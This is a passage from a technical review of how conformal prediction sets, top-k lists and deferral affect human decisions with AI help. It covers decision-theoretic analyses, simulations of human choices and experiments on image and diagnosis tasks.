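The premise that the full set leaves people's behaviour unchanged is easier to satisfy. The causal model of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumes that the coverage level affects a person's answer only through the set on display. A doctor would then respond to a full list the same way whether the previous ten cases showed one label or all of them. But a doctor used to short sets may take a full list as a sign that the AI is unsure, and may look more carefully or give up sooner. When the set is full, the designer could hide the list and just ask for a diagnosis. The doctor would still know that the AI had not narrowed the options, but this is also true when a deferral system hands over a case. These effects therefore weaken the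 comparison with deferral less than the comparison with a doctor who has no AI.

If the person's time is valuable, the best set for accuracy may not be the best overall. Suppose a designer values the time a person spends on one case as much as t correct decisions. A set with several labels is worth showing only if it raises accuracy on that case by more than t over the AI's own answer. The containment argument still holds if the designer chooses sets by accuracy minus the value of the person's time and lets the AI decide alone when a set has one label, because both of deferral's options remain available and take the same amount of the person's time. The argument fails if the designer chooses sets only for accuracy, because a doctor may then have to spend time on a case to gain a fraction of a percentage point.

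## What a set tells the person and what it leaves out

A designer who knows how people respond to every set can search for the most helpful one, but the person who receives it still has to decide how to use it. Hullman and colleagues argue that decision theory gives no general rule for this, even for someone perfectly rational. It does give one for calibrated scores, where labels scored at 0.55, for example, are right 55% of the time. Calibrated scores show how strongly the AI favours each label. A prediction set lists the candidates without ranking them, so it can look the same whether the AI's top label is narrowly or far ahead of the others.

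### Two cases behind one set

Suppose a conformal system includes every label that scores at least 0.10. In a close case, labels 1 and 2 score 0.55 and 0.45. In a lopsided case, they score 0.88 and 0.12. Both cases produce the set {1, 2}. The doctor also has evidence that the AI lacks, perhaps something the patient said on the phone. This evidence is three times as likely if label 2 is true as if label 1 is true.

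If the doctor's evidence is independent of the AI's scores given the true label, Bayes' rule combines the two by tripling the score for label 2. In the close case, the weights become 0.55 for label 1 and 1.35 for label 2, so label 2 has a 71% chance of being right. In the lopsided case, they become 0.88 and 0.36, so label 1 has a 71% chance. The doctor should choose label 2 in the close case and label 1 in the lopsided one, but cannot tell which case it is from the set {1, 2} alone.

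Hullman and colleagues' framework measures the value of the missing information. A decision problem has an unknown state (here the true label), a signal (what the display shows), a choice of actions, and a loss for each combination of action and state. The benchmark is the average loss of an ideal person who knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. A display's value is how much it lowers that loss. The framework evaluates decisions by what the person could have known, so a doctor who picks melanoma because it is the most likely diagnosis has decided well, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

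Suppose the two cases are equally common, the scores are calibrated, and the doctor's evidence points to the true label three times out of four. Without the AI, the ideal doctor follows the evidence and is right 75% of the time. The set {1, 2} appears in every case, so seeing it doesn't improve the doctor's accuracy. With the scores, the doctor follows the evidence in the close case (75%) and picks label 1 in the lopsided case (88%), for an average of 81.5%, which is 6.5 percentage points higher than without the AI.

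With a cut-off of 0.15, the set for the lopsided case would be {1}, so the doctor could tell the two cases apart and accuracy would rise to 81.5% here too. The value of a set therefore depends on whether the cut-off falls between cases that call for different decisions, and a coverage target does not ensure this.

### Several ways to use the same set

Someone who has only calibrated probabilities can use the same rule for every decision problem, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set doesn't give the probabilities needed to calculate that loss. An ideal person could find them by checking past records for how often each label was true when this exact set appeared, but with many labels, most sets will have appeared rarely or never. A person who knew exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from the set.

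Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies that real people might follow. In their example, three diagnoses A, B and C have base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the system shows {B, C} with 95% coverage.

| Strategy | What the person does with {B, C} | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Use past records | Looks up which diagnosis was true when {B, C} appeared | The most frequent one |
| Check a prior judgement | Gives B and C 95% between them, in proportion to their base rates | B (63%) |
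| Check, allowing for similarity | Also counts A as a candidate because it resembles B | A |
| Treat members as equal | Gives B and C 50% each | B or C at random |
| Save attention | Looks only for signs of B and C | Depends on the signs |
| Guard against the worst | Picks the diagnosis whose costliest error within the set is smallest | C, if missing C costs more |

People given the same set and the same base rates can thus reach any of the three diagnoses. Some of the strategies rest on mistakes, such as applying the average coverage of 95% to this one set. Depending on the task, the strategies that depart from Bayes' rule may even do worse than ignoring the set and relying on base rates. People seem to differ in the strategies they use. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling study in which some participants checked their own answer against the set and others used the set to limit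 the answers they considered.

A reader commenting on Hullman's 2024 blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* warned that people may also assume that sets with one label are right at least as often as the coverage level. Sets can reach 80% coverage on average even if those with one label are right only 70% of the time. A doctor who assumes a single label has an 80% chance of being right is then overconfident in the cases where the display looks most certain.

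### A long enough list with scores contains the set

A top-k list with scores gives an ideal person at least as much information as a prediction set, provided that the list contains the whole set and the person knows the cut-off. The person can recover the set by crossing out every label that scores below the cut-off, and can therefore use any strategy that works with the set. Someone who has only the set {1, 2} cannot recover the labels' scores, such as 0.55 and 0.45. Recovering the set does not require calibrated scores, but the scores must be calibrated for the person to read them as probabilities.

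The first condition matters for short lists. With a cut-off of 0.15, the blurred photograph's set was {1, 2, 3}, but a top-2 list shows only the two highest scores, 0.40 and 0.35. The other two labels share the remaining 0.25, and the doctor cannot tell whether label 3 scored 0.20, which would put it in the set, or 0.125, which would not. A top-3 list would settle this by showing label 3's score.

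The argument also does not apply to lists without scores, which give no indication of the model's uncertainty, whereas a set's length gives at least a hint of it. Researchers have run experiments on lists both with and without scores, and the two kinds of experiment test different things.

### When scores mislead

Defenders of sets can reply that real scores are often miscalibrated, and that hiding a misleading score can improve accuracy. Suppose the gap between 0.55 and 0.88 is an artefact, and label 1 is true in 71.5% of both kinds of case. A doctor who trusts the scores still picks label 1 in every lopsided case and is right in 71.5% of them, which brings overall accuracy to about 73%. A doctor who sees only {1, 2} and follows the evidence stays at 75%.

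Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that fully calibrating the scores without harming accuracy requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of labels. They also show that a weaker condition, decision calibration, can be enough. For each action, it requires the scores to be right on average over all the cases in which they would lead to that action. Acting as if the scores were true then gives the best expected result in the worst situation the condition allows.

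This result helps a person who relies on the scores alone, but it is not enough for the doctor with extra evidence. A person using the scores to maximize accuracy would choose label 1 in both example cases, so decision calibration requires only that label 1 be true in 71.5% of these cases overall. Scores could meet that requirement even if the difference between 0.55 and 0.88 were meaningless, and the doctor needs that difference to know when to override the AI.

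People can also misuse good scores. Hullman and colleagues consider people who round a high probability up to certainty. A doctor who treats the most probable label as certain would choose label 1 in both cases and be right 71.5% of the time, no better than the AI alone. The same doctor might do better with an unordered set, because they would have to choose from it using their own evidence.

Some possible benefits of sets are hard to put into a formula. In the blog post, Hullman suggests that seeing several candidates could remind a hurried doctor of a condition they had overlooked, though it could also distract them with conditions that do not apply. A shortlist also leaves the person fewer labels to consider when there are a thousand possible ones. A list with scores could have the same effects, so these benefits are a clearer reason to prefer sets over single recommendations than over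 lists.

### Protection against the worst case

Sets have a firmer justification when the decision maker cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a person who wants a floor under the result. For each case x the person takes an action a(x) and receives a promised minimum utility ν(x), such that

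P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the utility of an action given the true label. The aim is to make the average floor as high as possible. Finance uses the same idea under the name "value at risk".

If this person knows only the set and its average coverage, and α is below 0.5, the best safeguard against unfavourable data is the max-min rule, which picks the action whose lowest utility over the labels in the set is highest. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a designer can build the sets around the person's utilities so that this rule achieves the same average floor as someone who knew the full probabilities. The designer can start from the best possible actions and floors, and include in each set every label for which the action reaches its floor. These sets have the required coverage, and the max-min rule recovers floors at least as high.

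In *Certified Decisions*, the economists Andrews and Chen (2025) prove a parallel result about an analyst who recommends an action together with a limit on its loss that holds with high probability. For any such recommendation, choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over some confidence set does at least as well.

Neither result shows that an off-the-shelf conformal set is optimal. The optimal set depends on how harmful each error would be, so two doctors who weigh errors differently may need different sets for the same photograph. Kiyani and colleagues show that applying a single cut-off to a score does not always produce the optimal sets.

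A floor that holds 95% of the time also says nothing about how bad the other 5% can be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise expected loss in the worst case instead. For a set S with coverage 1 − α, the worst expected loss of an action a is

L(a) = in(a) + α × max(0, out(a) − in(a)),

where in(a) is the largest loss the action can cause if the true label is in the set, and out(a) is the largest if it is not. The most unfavourable distribution puts probability 1 − α on the worst label inside the set and α on the worst label outside it, unless the worst label of all is already inside. The best action is the one with the smallest L(a).

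Wang and Dobriban's chest X-ray example shows what the second term does. The possible labels are normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, and the set contains only "normal". Doing nothing has a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and up to 100 if not. Further testing has a loss of 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 otherwise. The max-min rule uses only the labels in the set, so it selects doing nothing. With α = 0.10, Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 0 + 0.10 × 100 = 10 for doing nothing and 6 for testing, so testing is the better choice. With α = 0.05, the value for doing nothing falls to 5, which makes it the better choice. Antibiotics and quarantine are worse choices at both levels.

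Wang and Dobriban tested these rules on real X-rays, with formulas rather than doctors making the decisions. With milder losses, trusting the calibrated scores gave the lowest average loss but far more critical mistakes, which means choosing the worst possible action for a serious condition. With losses of up to 100, their method almost eliminated critical mistakes and nearly matched the average loss of trusting the scores. Their theory assumes coverage for each individual case, which conformal methods cannot generally guarantee. The good results came with ordinary average coverage, so the theory does not guarantee those results.

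The worst-case justification for sets fails if the aim is to give the right answer as often as possible. Every wrong answer then has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0. Once a set has two or more labels, L(a) equals 1 for every answer, because the truth could always be another label in the set. The max-min rule also rates every answer the same. Worst-case reasoning can therefore support using sets to choose between treatments with unequal risks, but it cannot help a doctor choose between labels 1 and 2 when both errors count the same.

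Treatment can change the outcome that the set is supposed to cover. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, show that the decision maker then needs a separate set of possible outcomes for each action. The guarantee has to cover the outcome of whichever action the decision maker chooses based on those sets. Diagnosis doesn't have this problem because the patient's condition does not depend on the doctor's answer.

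### Knowledge that the AI lacks

The worst-case results also assume that the person knows nothing beyond the AI's output. But hospitals often keep doctors involved because they may notice things the model never receives. Hullman and colleagues point out that scores calibrated on the AI's inputs can then be wrong for the patient in front of the doctor. In the extreme case, the AI's inputs are unrelated to the diagnosis and the doctor's private information is enough to determine it. A doctor who deferred to the AI's score, even a perfectly calibrated one, would then be ignoring the only useful evidence.

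The doctor with three-to-one evidence could simply triple the score for label 2 because the evidence was new to the AI. If the evidence had instead come from the same photograph, and the AI had already made full use of it, tripling the score would count it twice, and the right choice would be label 1 in both cases. The doctor has to judge how much of what they know is already in the score, and neither a set nor a list shows this.

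Hullman and colleagues' ideal solution is a prediction that remains calibrated given both the person's forecast and the AI's. A system can provide that only if it takes the person's judgement as an input, but a conventional system produces its prediction set before the person has given a judgement.

### When the person proposes the first set

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the usual order. The person first proposes a set of candidates H, and the AI then removes some labels and adds others to produce a joint set C. The designer chooses two error rates, ε and δ, and the procedure guarantees that

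- if H contains the true label, C keeps it with probability at least 1 − ε;
- if H misses the true label, C adds it with probability at least 1 − δ.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets meeting both conditions use two cut-offs, one for labels that the person proposed and one for all the others. Suppose a doctor proposes {3, 4} for the blurred photograph, and the system keeps proposed labels that score at least 0.10 and adds others that score at least 0.38. The system drops label 4, which scores 0.05, keeps label 3, which scores 0.20, and adds label 1, which scores 0.40, so the joint set is {1, 3}. To find the cut-offs, the designer splits the calibration cases by whether the person's set contained the true label and applies the usual conformal calculation to each group. The procedure requires only past sets from the same source, not a model of how the person thinks.

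In a test on noisy images with 16 possible labels, the most popular human label was right 72.5% of the time. The designers aimed to keep 95% of these right answers and recover 70% of the missed ones, which means about 88% coverage. The joint sets reached 88.2% with an average of 1.36 labels, while conformal sets from the AI alone needed 1.48 for the same coverage. On synthetic medical records, with GPT-5 as the AI, coverage rose from 71% to 91% with 1.59 labels, against 1.76 for the AI alone. The "human" sets came from pooled annotations in the first test and a rule-based diagnostic system in the second, so people did not respond to the AI in either test.

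Because the output is a set, these figures measure coverage and size, and someone still has to pick one label. In the image test, a person choosing from the joint sets would need to pick the correct label from more than 82% of the sets that contained it to match the 72.5% accuracy of the most popular human label. Noorani and colleagues state that their "complementarity" means recovering labels that the person missed, not making more accurate final decisions.

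A successor extends the procedure to conversations. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), the person and the AI exchange messages and revised sets over several rounds, and the person learns the true answer afterwards. Users define what counts as harm, for example that the AI's set omitted the true answer in a round when the person's set contained it. After each problem the algorithm loosens its cut-off if such an error occurred and tightens it slightly if not. Over T problems, the share with a harm error is at most

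ε + (1 + η)/(ηT),

where η is the size of the adjustments, and a matching limit holds for failures to supply an answer that the person lacked. With η = 0.05 and 1,000 problems, the allowance above the target is about two percentage points. The limits hold however the person behaves, even if they change their habits in response to the AI, but they apply only to errors in the AI's sets.

Noorani and colleagues also tested this version with 50 people, who completed 1,000 trials in all. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second, guessed the number of target shapes as a range of three consecutive integers, and revised the range after seeing the AI's set. In one variant of the system, people whose first range contained the true number dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 35.3% when the set did not. In another variant, people whose first range missed the true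 number added it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 6.4% when the set did not.

Part of these gaps may reflect the images, since objects may also be harder for people to count when the true number is missing from the AI's set. Better evidence comes from the random assignment of participants to versions with different error targets. People lost correct ranges more often under the looser harm target and recovered from mistakes more often under the stricter target for supplying missing answers, so the AI's sets influenced their judgements. But a final range counted as correct if it contained the true number, so participants never had to choose one answer. They also all used some version of this procedure, so the study does not show how it compares with a single recommendation or a top-k list.

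## Simulations with modelled human choices

Every comparison so far depends on how accurately people choose from a set. Testing every possible set with people would be impractical, so several research groups simulate the choices. They take records of people's unaided answers, use a rule to predict how the same people would choose from fewer options, and calculate the resulting accuracy. In these simulations, tuned conformal sets usually beat the AI alone, the unaided person and the best top-k list. The weak point is the choice rule, which overestimated real people's accuracy when De Toni and colleagues checked it.

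### From unaided answers to choices from a set

The usual rule is the multinomial logit model, which economists use to predict choices among products or means of transport. For each true label y, it gives every label y′ a preference u_y′y. A person choosing from a set S that contains the true label picks it with probability

exp(u_yy) / (sum of exp(u_y′y) over labels y′ in S).

Straitouri and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, set u_y′y to the logarithm of the confusion-matrix entry C_y′y. The formula then becomes the ratio in De Toni and colleagues' accuracy estimate,

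C_yy / (sum of C_y′y over labels y′ in S).

Suppose label 2 is the true diagnosis, and unaided doctors pick labels 1 to 4 in 20%, 50%, 25% and 5% of such cases. The simulated doctor picks label 2 from {1, 2, 3} with probability 0.50/0.95, or 53%. The probability rises to 0.50/0.70, or 71%, for {1, 2} and 0.50/0.55, or 91%, for {2, 4}. The simulated doctor is still two and a half times as likely to pick label 2 as label 1 from any set that contains both.

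The denominator is never more than 1, so a set that contains the truth cannot make the simulated doctor less accurate than an unaided one. The model also does not include attention, trust or fatigue. The simulated doctor uses each set in the same way, no matter how many came before it or whether any of them left out the truth.

The model covers only forced choice, in which the person must pick a label from the set. Straitouri and colleagues point out that discrete choice theory offers little guidance on when people would pick a label outside it. For the same reason, the simulations do not include a single recommendation that the person may override. In their comparisons with prediction sets, "the AI alone" means full automation.

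### Conformal sets and top-k lists on CIFAR-10H

Straitouri and colleagues' main test used CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes and about 50 human answers per photograph. The average person was right 94.7% of the time. The researchers built a confusion matrix from these answers to simulate a person using the system, and no real person used it. They tuned the conformal cut-off for the simulated person, using 1,500 images for calibration and 1,500 for estimating accuracy.

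| Classifier | AI alone | Best top-k list | Tuned conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PreResNet-110 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| DenseNet | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The simulated person made at most half as many errors with the conformal sets as with the top-k lists. A list with k = 1 only reproduces the AI's accuracy, so the best lists must have shown at least two labels for every image. The conformal sets held little more than one label on average. They gave the simulated person no choice on most images and offered alternatives only where the classifier was unsure.

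Part of this advantage probably comes from the way the simulation models human choices. Suppose people mistake cats for dogs in 5% of cat photographs, nearly all of them blurred. A single confusion matrix spreads those mistakes evenly, so a simulated person shown {cat, dog} errs about 5% of the time even when the cat is clear. A top-2 list allows this error on every image, while a conformal set prevents it on clear images by showing only "cat". Real people would seldom choose "dog" for a clear cat, whatever the list. The matrix also understates how often people err on blurred photographs, which favours the conformal sets because those are the photographs for which they contain several labels.

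Straitouri and colleagues partly addressed this by using separate matrices for easy, medium and hard images, based on how many people had labelled each image correctly. The accuracy of the conformal sets fell to 98.1%, 98.3% and 98.7%, still well above that of both the person and the AI. The paper gives no top-k results for this version, so it is unclear how much of the gap between sets and lists would remain.

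In their 2024 work on harm, Straitouri and colleagues used human answers from two studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and the rate of harm.

### Which partners gain most

Artificial data let researchers vary the accuracy of the person and the AI separately. Straitouri and colleagues did this for tasks with ten labels, again with a tuned cut-off. The cells show the simulated person's accuracy with the prediction sets.

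| Person alone | AI at 30% | AI at 50% | AI at 70% | AI at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The team gains most over its better member when the two are about equally accurate. A person and an AI that are each right half the time reach 68% accuracy together. When one is right 90% of the time and the other 30%, the team gains at most one percentage point. More accurate people do best with longer sets, since they can use the extra coverage without being confused by the extra labels.

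The relative improvement over unaided accuracy grew with the number of labels, from 48% with ten labels to 69% with 100, averaged over the four simulated people with 400 cases each for calibration and estimation. It grew because the simulated people, as the researchers built them, spread their wrong answers almost evenly across all the other labels. For example, a person who is right half the time might see a set of five labels that includes the correct one. With ten labels in total, the set contains four of the nine wrong ones, and the model predicts 69% accuracy. With 100 labels, the set contains only four of the 99 wrong ones, and the predicted accuracy rises to 96%.

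Real people's mistakes tend to concentrate on a few similar labels, which an AI is also likely to include in its set. De Toni and colleagues came closer to this by simulating the person with a second classifier, trained on different examples from the same task with noise added to one feature. With ten labels, a person who was right 49% of the time and an AI that was right 50% of the time reached only 59% accuracy with ordinary conformal sets, compared with 68% in the table above. With 50 labels, a similar pair reached 66%, compared with 80% in Straitouri and colleagues' simulation. The tasks differed in other ways too, but simulating evenly spread mistakes probably makes sets look more helpful than they are.

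The simulations suggest that tuning a cut-off takes less data than Straitouri and colleagues' 13-point bound implies. In their ten-label tasks, the average relative gain was 47.6% with 160 cases each for calibration and estimation, compared with 48.7% with 1,200.

### When removing a label misleads the person

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists three kinds of added option that change people's relative preferences among the others, contrary to the model: a near-duplicate of an option, a similar option, and a decoy clearly worse than one of the others. In the best-known example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. Under the model, adding an otherwise identical blue bus should reduce the chance of driving to a third. In practice, the blue bus would mostly take passengers from the red one.

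With diagnoses, too, a doctor whose preferred label is removed may switch to a similar wrong one. Straitouri and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding a share p of the removed labels' probability to the wrong labels still in the set. In the earlier example, the set {1, 2} removes labels that doctors pick 30% of the time. The simulated doctor is right 71% of the time at p = 0, 59% at p = 0.5 and 50% at p = 1. At p = 1, a set with several labels is no better than no set, because all the removed probability goes to wrong labels.

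The simulated person on CIFAR-10H still benefited at p = 1, even though the search for a cut-off continued to assume p = 0. At p = 1, the whole benefit came from sets that contained only the true label, where the AI in effect made the decision. The result supports automating the cases on which an accurate AI is confident, but it does not show that people gain from choosing among several labels. The test goes as far as making sets of several labels useless even when they contain the true one. It does not cover sets that make people do worse than they would alone, for instance by suggesting a tempting wrong answer they had not considered.

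### Sets built around the person's confusions

De Toni and colleagues used the same choice model to compare their greedy method with conformal prediction. They used ImageNet16H, which has 1,200 photographs in 16 classes at four levels of visual noise, with about six human answers per noisy image.

| Noise level | Person alone | AI alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
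| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Most of the improvement over the unaided person comes from using sets at all, and the greedy method adds little. Its lead at noise levels 95 and 110 is smaller than the typical variation between random splits of the data. The greedy method helps more when the person is often wrong and there are many labels. In an artificial task with 50 labels, where the AI alone was 50% accurate and the person alone 30%, accuracy was 57% with conformal sets and 67% with greedy sets.

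The greedy method improves accuracy by separating labels that the person confuses. In one artificial task, its sets included both the true label and the person's most common wrong answer two to three times less often than conformal sets did, although the greedy sets were longer overall. Another artificial task shows why coverage is a poor guide to accuracy. Conformal sets contained the true label in 64% of cases and greedy sets in only 50%, yet the simulated person was right 34% of the time with conformal sets and 36% with greedy ones. When the set contained the true label, the person chose it about 53% of the time with conformal sets and 73% with greedy sets.

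The greedy method had an important advantage in this comparison because it used the exact model that generated the simulated answers. The conformal methods also had an advantage, since they used the α that performed best on the test images. The greedy method could lose its small lead with real people, whose choices follow no known formula.

De Toni and colleagues could check the model against real choices at noise level 110, because Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had collected people's answers for every conformal set that one calibration sample could produce. The model tended to overestimate accuracy, but simulated and real accuracy followed the same general trend as α changed. A simulation may therefore help to find a reasonable cut-off even if its accuracy figures are too high. However, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that a cut-off learned from people's actual choices gave higher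 accuracy than one tuned with the logit model. De Toni and colleagues' check covered only conformal sets, which never skip a label in the AI's ranking, so it does not show how people would respond to greedy sets that do.

### Choosing among several experts

Two simulations from 2025 use prediction sets to decide whose judgement to rely on. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) first ask every expert for an unaided answer. Their algorithm finds the label in the conformal set that these answers best support, giving more weight to experts whose records show they are reliable on the labels in question. It keeps the experts whose answers fit that label, asks them to choose again from the set, and takes the majority's choice.

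With five simulated experts on CIFAR-10H, this method was right 98.1% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the classifier. One expert choosing from conformal sets reached 96.6% to 97.7%. A fairer comparison, because it also uses five people, is a rule that combined five answers with the AI's scores, which reached 97.2% to 97.9%. In the same paper, a formula that merged a single person's unaided answer with the AI's scores reached 97.2% to 97.8%. This was slightly more than the single expert with conformal sets reached under each of the three classifiers, so someone who has already answered may not need to see a set.

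Paat and Shen also replaced the conformal sets with top-k lists and kept the rest of the procedure. On CIFAR-10H, sets with an average of 5.3 labels beat lists of six and ten. On ImageNet16H, sets with an average of 2.8 labels beat lists of four, eight and 16. These differences were statistically significant.

The five experts rarely miss the true label when the set includes it, so accuracy depends mainly on how often it does (coverage). On CIFAR-10H, raising α from 1% to 5% reduced the average set size only from 1.17 to 0.97 labels, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 94.9%, almost exactly the 95% target coverage. The method assumes that the experts make errors independently, and it saves little work because all of them must answer every case first. With only 100 calibration images, it was not significantly better than having all five choose from the sets and vote.

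*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the prediction set to route cases, without showing it to anyone. If the set has one label, the AI's answer is final. If it has several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of distinguishing those labels. For the set {1, 2}, that record consists of past cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer were 1 or 2. An expert with mediocre overall accuracy can therefore receive the cases that require a distinction they make well.

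Bary and colleagues compared this routing with systems trained to defer, using CIFAR-10H and HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images for which they had to simulate the experts. The ranges cover results from three classifiers.

| | Set-based routing | Most accurate type of trained system |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H: accuracy | 99.2–99.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10H: cases sent to people | 49–64% | 100% |
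| HAM10000: accuracy | 89.6–90.8% | 89.2–90.2% |
| HAM10000: cases sent to people | 32–39% | 7–15% |

The trained systems used 50,000 answers per expert on CIFAR-10H, and the set-based method used 1,500. Bary and colleagues estimate that the best trained system would need at least 11,400 answers to be reliably more accurate than the set-based method. On the skin images, the trained system sent fewer cases to people partly because its classifier had received extra training.

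Simulating deferral requires fewer assumptions about behaviour than simulating choices from sets. An expert who receives a deferred case sees no candidates, so recorded unaided answers are a reasonable substitute for that expert's answers. Neither simulation compares all the forms of help on the same images. Paat and Shen compare sets with lists but include no deferral system, and the experts in Bary and colleagues' simulation never choose from a set or a list.

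## Experiments comparing sets with a single answer

Simulated people use every set in the same way, so researchers need experiments to test whether real people decide better with a set than with the AI's top answer alone. Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the value of conformal sets for human decisions "remains elusive". Evidence from lay people is still limited. In a small early comparison, people were equally accurate with both displays but trusted the sets much more. In a far larger experiment, people who had to choose from well-tuned sets did clearly better than they would have done alone, but they outperformed the AI's own answers by at most a few percentage points.

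### Equal accuracy in an early comparison

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, recruited 30 people online and divided them into two groups of 15. Everyone labelled the same 18 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One group saw the model's top label next to each image. The other saw a conformal prediction set with a coverage target of 90%, built with a method that discourages large sets. Both groups were free to choose a label the AI had not shown. On scales from 1 to 10, participants also rated how useful the predictions were, how confident they were in their own answers and, at the end, how much they trusted the model.

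The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two displays had the same effect.

| | Single recommendation | Prediction set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 76% | 76% | 0.999 |
| Accuracy, easiest third | 90% | 87% | 0.49 |
| Accuracy, hardest third | 64% | 66% | 0.83 |
| Usefulness | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Confidence | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.08 |
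| Trust | 5.87 | 8.00 | below 0.001 |

The paper's abstract states that conformal sets improve the performance of human-AI teams compared with the top answer alone. The body of the paper reports no significant difference in accuracy in this experiment, so the claim holds only if "performance" includes how people felt about the help.

The experiment also does not show that the two displays are equally good. Each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the difference between them has a margin of about seven. With 15 people per group, the true difference would have to be about ten points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points, which would matter in a clinic.

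The choice of images also affects the result. Babbar and colleagues divided the test images into three levels of difficulty, according to how uncertain the model was, and took six from each. At each level they chose two images for which the top label was wrong but the set contained the right one. The single recommendation was therefore right for 12 of the 18 images (67%), close to the model's usual accuracy of about 65%. The sets contained the true label for all 18, although their target was only 90%, so the experiment did not test how people respond when the set leaves out the true label.

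This selection favoured the sets, which makes the equal accuracy more surprising. The sets always contained the right answer, but people using them still missed it 24% of the time. People given single recommendations reached 76% accuracy even though the AI was right only 67% of the time, so they must have corrected at least 28% of its errors (r ≥ 0.28 in the earlier notation), and more if they also rejected some of its right answers. On these images, those corrections offset the sets' 33-point advantage in coverage.

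Both groups did better than the AI alone on these images, but the experiment had no group without AI help, so it cannot establish complementarity. Babbar and colleagues asked 20 other people to label 15 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images unaided, and they were right 69% of the time. The images were different, so the 69% is not a fair baseline for the 76%.

Zhang and colleagues' image-labelling experiment mainly compared prediction sets with top-k lists, but it also had a group that saw only the top answer.

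### Why people trusted the sets more

The trust gap of more than two points is large for a ten-point scale and unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small sample. But the two groups' experiences differed in more than the number of labels shown.

One difference between the groups was the wording. In an example from the questionnaire, one group read that the classifier's top prediction was "orange", while the other read that the classifier was "90% sure" that the true label was orange or pear, so only the second group received a statement of confidence. People might have trusted a single recommendation more if it had also come with a percentage. The "90% sure" wording also repeats the misreading of coverage described earlier.

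The hand-picked images may also have contributed to the higher trust in the sets. One group worked with an AI that was wrong on a third of the images, while the other group's AI gave sets that always included the correct answer. Participants who recognised some of the objects could notice how often their AI was right, and it would then be reasonable to trust the sets more because of their better coverage. With randomly chosen images, about one set in ten would have missed the correct answer, and trust might have been lower.

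The ratings show that people valued the alternatives most on the hardest images, where usefulness was 7.28 for the sets and 5.30 for the single recommendations. On the easiest images, where the sets were short, usefulness was nearly the same for both (6.35 and 6.07). People with sets were significantly more confident in their answers on the easiest images (8.82 against 7.88) but no more accurate. A designer who judged the displays by ratings alone would choose the sets without knowing that they had left accuracy unchanged.

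### Forced choice, from sixteen labels down to one

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran a much larger experiment on forced choice. They used the 1,200 ImageNet16H photographs at noise level 110, with 16 possible labels such as bear, clock and truck. A conformal predictor that follows the AI's ranking can produce only 16 non-empty sets for each photograph: the top label, the top two, and so on up to all 16. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, about 70 each, which covered all 19,200 combinations of photograph and set. In the forced-choice version, each question offered only the labels in the set.

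Because the researchers had answers for every possible set, they could calculate how accurate people would be with any cut-off, without the choice model needed in the simulations. For each photograph, they worked out which set the cut-off would produce and looked up how people had answered when they saw that set. Their 120 calibration photographs allowed 120 different cut-offs, and they tested all of them on the other 1,080 photographs.

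People who chose from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI's top label was right 84.8% of the time. When a set contained the true label, people were more likely to pick it from a small set than from a large one, except on photographs so easy that people were nearly always right anyway. Part of this difference may arise because a small set contains the true label only if the AI ranked that label near the top, and photographs where it did so may also be easier for people.

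As α increases from near zero, the sets shrink and accuracy rises to a peak. Beyond the peak, the sets omit the correct answer too often and accuracy falls. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's published graph marks the best setting without giving its accuracy as a number, but the graph's scale ends below 90%. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) calculated that people with free choice were right about 85% of the time when the sets had a 95% coverage target. Forced choice did better than free choice at all the competitive settings, so its peak must lie between roughly 85% and 90%.

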